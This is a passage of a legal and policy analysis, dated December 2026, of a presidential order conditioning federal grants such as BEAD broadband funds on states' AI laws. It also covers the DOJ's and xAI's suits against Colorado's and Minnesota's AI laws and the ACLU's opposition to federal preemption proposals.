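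The order's clause about consistency with law is a weaker defense of section 5(a), under which the Commerce Department's notice "must provide" that states with listed laws are ineligible. The 2017 sanctuary order had a similar clause, and the Ninth Circuit refused to let it override the command it accompanied. McKeown relied on that decision when the government promised to enforce its new conditions narrowly. If the broadband statute doesn't allow states to be excluded over their AI laws, section 5(a) either has no effect or requires the department to act illegally.

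### What the broadband statute allows

Congress divided the BEAD money by formula, with a minimum for each state and most of the rest depending on how many homes and businesses lacked service. It left the approval of states' plans to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the program. NTIA must decide whether a state's proposed spending fits a list of permitted uses, is in the public interest and serves the statute's purposes. The permitted uses include installing Wi-Fi in apartment buildings, helping people get devices, and anything else NTIA finds necessary for the program's goals.

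The administration probably has its best chance under the public-interest test. The order requires NTIA to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband networks. Arielle Roth, who heads the agency, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

The argument has some merit, since AI services need fast connections and give people a reason to buy them. But a law that makes a developer publish its safety protocol doesn't make it harder to lay cable in a rural county, and Bullock finds the argument hard to take seriously. The test also concerns how a state would use the money, whereas the order would exclude a state whatever it proposed to build or buy. NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) criticized the Biden administration for loading the program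 with "non-statutory burdens", and a condition about AI laws would be another such burden.

The states' bigger problem is getting a court to rule on any of this. The Ninth Circuit decided the August case under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside agency actions that go beyond what a statute allows. Bullock notes that Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from that act. In suits under the BEAD statute, judges can overturn NTIA's decisions only for something like corruption, fraud or misconduct.

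States could argue that the statute's limits on court review don't apply because NTIA has acted entirely outside the statute. Courts seldom accept this argument, and in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass. States could also sue under the Constitution, but in *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025) the federal appeals court in Washington held that foreign-aid groups could not turn a complaint that the administration had ignored spending statutes into a constitutional claim. States can argue, as the aid groups could not, that the condition itself violates the limits in *Pennhurst* and *Dole*. Still, a state could lose its case even if the ACLU is right about the president's powers.

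A state that won in court might not be paid quickly either. Clark (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds most of block on Trump spending freeze* that the First Circuit upheld most of an order against the administration's 2025 freeze on grants and loans in March 2026. But the judges removed the part requiring agencies to "release and transmit" the paused money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Halt on White House Spending Freeze Upheld by First Circuit*. Bullock thinks the prospect of a years-long delay could be enough to deter some states from passing AI laws.

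The "after the fact" part of the ACLU's claim is more open to dispute than its statement suggests. NTIA told each state its share in June 2023, and two years later it withdrew its approval of all non-deployment spending. When Trump signed the order, states therefore had an allocation but no current permission to spend the leftover part. The government could argue that a new condition doesn't change the terms for a state that never accepted them. States would answer that they had planned around sums Congress's formula gave them, and the Ninth Circuit did treat terms added to conditional awards as after-the-fact. The states probably have the stronger argument. For a new grant under section 5(b), though, a condition announced before anyone applies isn't retroactive.

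### California's figures

California has more AI laws at stake than any other state, and NTIA allocated it about $1.86 billion in 2023. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the state accepted $1.4 billion of that in November 2026 to build networks. That leaves about $460 million.

That is a quarter of California's allocation, while nationally about half of the program's money is left over. It is also a one-time payment, worth less than 0.2% of the more than $300 billion the state spends in a year. Bullock considers the order's plan arguably coercive under the Constitution, but California's sum looks much more like the highway money in *Dole* than the Medicaid money in *NFIB*. Poorer states with large rural populations could make a stronger case for coercion, though their sums would also be far below 10% of their budgets.

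Consumer advocates had urged California to refuse its $1.4 billion because they feared the attached conditions would in effect nullify the state's net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. The state's utilities commission accepted the money anyway and wrote to the Commerce Department that the conditions were vague and did not override state law. The complaint about vagueness is close to an argument under *Pennhurst*. Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, found that the administration gave the letter little weight.

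Even California, which can supposedly afford to refuse broadband money, accepted the $1.4 billion. But that is three times what it could lose over AI, and the state insisted as it took the money that it would keep enforcing its laws.

### Schools and nutrition

The ACLU also warned that the order endangered money for schools and nutrition. Section 5(b) covers "discretionary" grants, a term with two meanings. In federal budgeting, a grant is discretionary if Congress decides each year how much to spend on it, unlike mandatory programs such as Medicaid. Bullock estimates that the federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary in this sense. In federal grant regulations, the word has a narrower meaning and covers only awards where the agency chooses who gets the money or how much they get.

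Congress votes each year on the main federal grants for schools in poor areas and for special education, so they are discretionary in the budget sense. But a formula fixes each state's share, and the Education Department doesn't choose who receives them. The same is true of WIC, which buys food for low-income mothers and young children. School lunches and food stamps are not discretionary in either sense, because federal law entitles everyone who qualifies to the benefit.

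The order does not define "discretionary". The narrower meaning, which excludes formula grants, fits better because the order tells agencies to look for grants they have power to condition. On that reading, the ACLU's warning holds only for competitive awards, such as those for teacher training or for bringing local farm produce into school kitchens. A state could lose some of these without any child missing a school lunch. The ACLU had some reason to worry, because the Transportation Department's immigration condition covered formula grants as well as discretionary ones. But an agency that attached a condition about AI laws to formula grants would be going beyond section 5(b) on this reading. It would also have a harder time defending the condition in court, because the agency has less say over grants set by a formula.

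### What had happened by December 2026

The Commerce Department does not appear to have published its list of onerous state laws or its BEAD notice by early December 2026, almost nine months after both were due. Roth told the House subcommittee in June that there was "no final decision" on the notice and that it would comply with the law. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat who co-sponsored a bill to repeal the order, replied that Congress had not made broadband money depend on whether a state regulates AI.

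In September NTIA announced that some of the remaining money would pay for another round of building, in places that earlier rounds had missed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026), checking the locations could take 97 days, bidding another 90 and federal approval 90 more, or about nine months in all. The agency was still finalising the lists of locations in October (Neenan, *NTIA Still Finalizing Eligible Locations for New BEAD Round*, 2026), so the process could easily run into the second half of 2027.

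The new round leaves less grant money at risk, because section 5(a) applies only to non-deployment funds and NTIA is moving some of those funds into building networks. NTIA has not yet set each state's spending cap for the round, so the amount that will remain for other purposes is unknown.

Members of both parties want the rest of the BEAD money released, and rural Republican states are among those waiting for it. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) describes a letter about the funds that six senators sent in September, including Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana.

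No state is known to have lost a grant under the order because of its AI law. No state has received its non-deployment money, including those with no significant AI laws, and NTIA gives other reasons for the delay, such as avoiding waste. This weakens the threat for now, since repealing an AI law would not get a state its money any sooner.

The threat to withhold grants does not seem to have stopped states from regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump warned them against it. Colorado's lawmakers moved to replace their 2024 law with a narrower one, but they faced a lawsuit and a governor who had long wanted to be rid of the law, so the grant threat probably wasn't the reason. The threat may have had more effect on cautious legislators who decided not to introduce bills, but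 nobody has counted those bills.

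## Court cases, Congress and the ACLU's allies

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over the order itself, including the ACLU, its state affiliates and the states. State leaders were preparing for legal action as soon as Trump signed, according to Route Fifty's *Trump AI preemption order likely to face legal challenges* (2025), and HR Dive reported that the attorneys general of New York and New Jersey planned to oppose the order. Democratic attorneys general have been willing to sue this administration, although none appears to have done so over this order. Colorado's Phil Weiser, for example, had filed or joined 80 lawsuits against the administration by September 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado*.

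The simplest explanation is that the order has not yet taken anything from anyone that a court could give back.

### What a plaintiff would need

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the defendant has caused or is about to cause. The ACLU lost *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) on this rule. Its clients, including lawyers and human-rights groups, feared that the government was intercepting their calls with people abroad, and they had spent money to avoid it. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that a feared harm must be "certainly impending", and that spending money on precautions against a less certain harm doesn't count as an injury. A state that hired lawyers in case it lost a grant would have the same problem.

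A plaintiff suing under the Administrative Procedure Act also needs a final agency decision, meaning one that ends the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. Signing the order doesn't count, because the president is not an agency under that act, as the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). The Commerce Department's list of onerous laws might not count either, since a list alone changes nobody's rights. A notice declaring listed states ineligible for broadband money would be much easier to challenge, although Congress limited court review of that program. The department does not appear to have issued either document. A plaintiff could instead sue directly under the Constitution, but would still have to show an injury.

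A state might be able to sue before it loses any federal money. In the 2018 sanctuary case, the Ninth Circuit let San Francisco and Santa Clara County do so because they had the policies that Trump's order targeted and stood to lose federal grants they were counting on. Colorado, the only state whose AI law the 2025 order names, could have made a similar argument, but it has since repealed that law.

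To sue over the order, the ACLU would need a client, such as a non-profit or a school district that had lost a grant over its state's AI law. It helped bring a similar case in September 2026, a class action for researchers whose grants the National Institutes of Health had blocked or ended using a list of 235 suspect keywords. Those researchers could point to an agency, a policy and missing money, but nobody can yet do the same for the AI order.

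### Colorado's 2024 law and xAI's lawsuit

In the main court case so far, the federal government is challenging Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205. The law covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and education. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the duties it imposed. Developers and deployers (the businesses that use the systems) had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to disclose how they had trained a system and what discrimination its intended uses might cause. Deployers had to assess the system's impact, run a risk-management programme and tell people when the system played a part in a decision about them.

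The law had few supporters among the officials responsible for it. Weiser shared Governor Jared Polis's worry about a patchwork of state rules. Legislators couldn't agree on how to amend the law, so they postponed its effective date, eventually to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in the federal court in Denver. It argued that the law compelled speech, favoured some viewpoints over others, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied people equal protection. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* says the complaint alleges that developers would have to abandon objective truth-seeking and promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. That is an odd description of the law, which covers lending and hiring tools, not what xAI's chatbot, Grok, tells users about racial justice. The claim about compelled speech was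 stronger, since the disclosure duties did compel it.

### The Justice Department's argument

On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on xAI's side, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. He had little choice, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal-protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The department used a law that Congress passed during the fight over segregation to oppose a state anti-discrimination law.

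The department argues that Colorado's law both compels discrimination and permits it. The first claim turns the order's objection about false results into a constitutional argument. The department expects businesses that fear liability to adjust their systems by race or sex, which its complaint calls "demographic calibration". Like the FTC, it has to rely on how businesses would behave out of fear, because the law's text required only reasonable care.

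The Supreme Court has never held that disparate-impact liability is unconstitutional. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), it accepted such liability under the Fair Housing Act by a 5–4 vote, but warned that racial quotas could raise constitutional problems. The Court is more conservative now, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that disparate-impact law and equal protection would conflict sooner or later. The department could eventually win this argument, but that would also put federal civil-rights statutes at risk.

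The department's better argument is that the law permits discrimination through an exemption. Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination left out systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The department overstated this by calling it a carve-out for "discriminatory algorithms". The exemption would cover a tool that showed a job advert to more women, but not one that favoured women among applicants. Still, advertising budgets are limited, so showing an advert to more women can mean showing it to fewer men. Judges have been suspicious of exceptions like this one since *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. A court that agreed with the department could strike out the exemption and leave the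 rest of the law in force.

The Justice Department used neither of the legal theories that the order names. Its memo creating the AI Litigation Task Force repeats the order's instruction to challenge state laws for regulating interstate commerce, but Cooper and colleagues noticed that the department's complaint doesn't mention effects on other states. They also noticed that its announcement doesn't mention the task force. The officials quoted in the announcement run the Civil Rights and Civil Divisions. One of them repeated the order's phrase about forcing models to "produce false results", so the order probably had some influence on the decision to intervene.

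### A pause without a ruling

Colorado has not answered any of this in court. Weiser's office did not oppose the intervention, and it agreed with xAI and the department to pause the case. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the pause on 27 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

Under Chung's order, xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the law to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continued. Weiser may not investigate or punish violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on that request. The order also covers any replacement law enacted in the same legislative session. The pause protects every company because the order does not limit it to xAI, although Cooper and colleagues described it as protecting xAI. Chung wrote that a pause would not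 harm people outside the case. That is debatable, because the job applicants and borrowers whom the law was meant to protect are outside the case. They lost little at first, since the law had not taken effect.

Colorado's legislature then replaced the law. On 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued, a state working group had proposed a much narrower law centred on transparency and notice. Lawmakers introduced a similar bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and the Senate passed it within a week, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. The bill repealed and replaced the 2024 law on 14 May, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but Colorado was already trying to replace the 2024 law. Sequeira's *Trump administration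 targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported in July that the repealed law was still at the centre of the federal campaign.

The change makes much of the federal complaint outdated. If the new law is mainly about notice, as the working group wanted, it will be hard to argue that it forces anyone to alter a model's outputs, because telling an applicant that software helped reject her doesn't change who gets the job. xAI's compelled speech claim would be less affected, since a notice is speech that the state requires.

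The case was still on hold in mid-November, and the only docket entry since April recorded a lawyer's withdrawal. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Weiser's office had scheduled a hearing on its proposed rules for 26 October. xAI's 28 days to file begin only when the rules are final. If Weiser adopted them on 15 December, for example, xAI would have until 12 January, and the judge might then take months to rule. The new law would be in force throughout, but the state could never penalise a company for violations committed before the pause ended.

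The ACLU has filed nothing in the case, according to the same docket. Outside groups usually wait for a motion before filing briefs, and there hasn't been one. The ACLU would probably support Colorado on hiring and lending tools, whose use it regards as conduct. It might have some sympathy for xAI if the company could show that the new law covered a general chatbot's output.

### Minnesota

The task force does not appear to have filed a suit of its own. In August 2026 the Justice Department instead backed xAI in a second case, this one against Minnesota, by filing a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party. Minnesota legislators had voted almost unanimously to ban "nudification" technology, which makes realistic fake images of people's intimate body parts. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation.

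Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes the Justice Department's filing, which cites the December order. The department objected that Minnesota's definition of an intimate part is broader than the federal one and would cover a fake picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. This drafting objection is fair, because a law that bans harmless pictures along with abusive ones can violate the First Amendment. The department also suggested that excessive state rules hinder national security, but that argument is less convincing here.

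On 4 September, the judge refused to block the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed to sue, and the judge did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day. The department's support did not overcome the delay, and the ruling does not indicate how the department's arguments would fare in a timely lawsuit.

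The case also bears out Bullock's warning that the order's child-safety exemption wouldn't restrain the Justice Department. Minnesota's law protects adults as well as children, so it is not purely a child-safety law. But Minnesota told the court about Grok's record, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimates that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. Commentators who expected officials to leave such laws alone have some reason to doubt that.

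### The ACLU in Congress

The ACLU's complaint in December 2025 was partly that Trump had gone around Congress, but it had also opposed the same result when Congress considered it. That June, it urged senators to strike the moratorium, although nobody doubted that Congress had the power to enact one.

Commenting on the AI Action Plan in July 2025, Venzke objected to its effect on civil rights as well as to the president's defiance of Congress. The plan directed the Federal Communications Commission to review state AI laws and called for removing references to diversity, misinformation and climate from the federal AI Risk Management Framework. The ACLU overstated the effect of these removals when it warned that they could preclude developers from considering discriminatory harms, because the framework is voluntary and developers may still consider those harms. But Colorado's 2024 law used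 the framework as a benchmark for deployers' risk programmes, so editing the framework could weaken that law without preempting it.

In June 2026 the ACLU opposed the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a much more serious offer than the moratorium. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft on 4 June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would preempt for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but leave alone laws on how people use or deploy them.

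In exchange, the draft would set federal rules on catastrophic risk, which the moratorium had not done. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage that risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office argued that safety standards like those in California, New York and Illinois "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level", with state attorneys general still able to enforce them.

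On the day the draft was released, Jina John said for the ACLU that it showed Congress had learned nothing from its earlier attempts. She didn't mention the three-year limit or the exemption for laws on deployment. Her warning about giving companies a "blank check to deploy" AI doesn't fit a draft that leaves regulation of deployment to the states.

She could have made a better argument. Bias often enters a hiring tool through its training data. Under the draft, Colorado could still make an employer test the tool it had bought, but it probably couldn't make the developer disclose how the tool was trained, as the 2024 law did. An employer can't easily find that out for itself. The draft's safety duties cover only catastrophes, so they wouldn't apply to a program that rejects older applicants. The draft would therefore remove some state protection against discrimination without replacing it.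 That is a reasonable policy ground for the ACLU's opposition, but the constitutional case against the order doesn't strengthen it.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes it as a separate bill drawn from the June draft. It covers audits, incident reports and catastrophic-risk assessments for the most advanced models, with heavier duties for larger developers. Its sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

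### Who else opposes preemption

Others also oppose the order, but they have their own reasons and mostly act separately from the ACLU. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil-rights groups, issued its own statement, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law issued a joint one with other organisations. Their concern about discrimination is closest to the ACLU's.

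Groups that worry about dangerous AI systems also fought the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, said the draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify preemption. He said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". By that test, a stricter safety bill could win over some of these groups without addressing biased hiring software, and the ACLU would lose their help.

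State officials from both parties have been more useful to the ACLU than any of these groups, because Republicans in Congress listen to them. The ACLU often notes that 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. The 36 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in November 2025 shared the ACLU's aim of preserving state AI laws, but they are defending their own powers and are not its partners. Some of them may want those powers for laws that the ACLU would oppose, such as restrictions on political deepfakes.

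In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general sent Congress a letter urging it to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). A federal framework can leave room for stricter state laws, and officials who have spent two years defending such laws would presumably insist on it. But Obernolte and Trahan's bill also offers a federal framework for AI development, and they could reasonably cite the letter in support of it.
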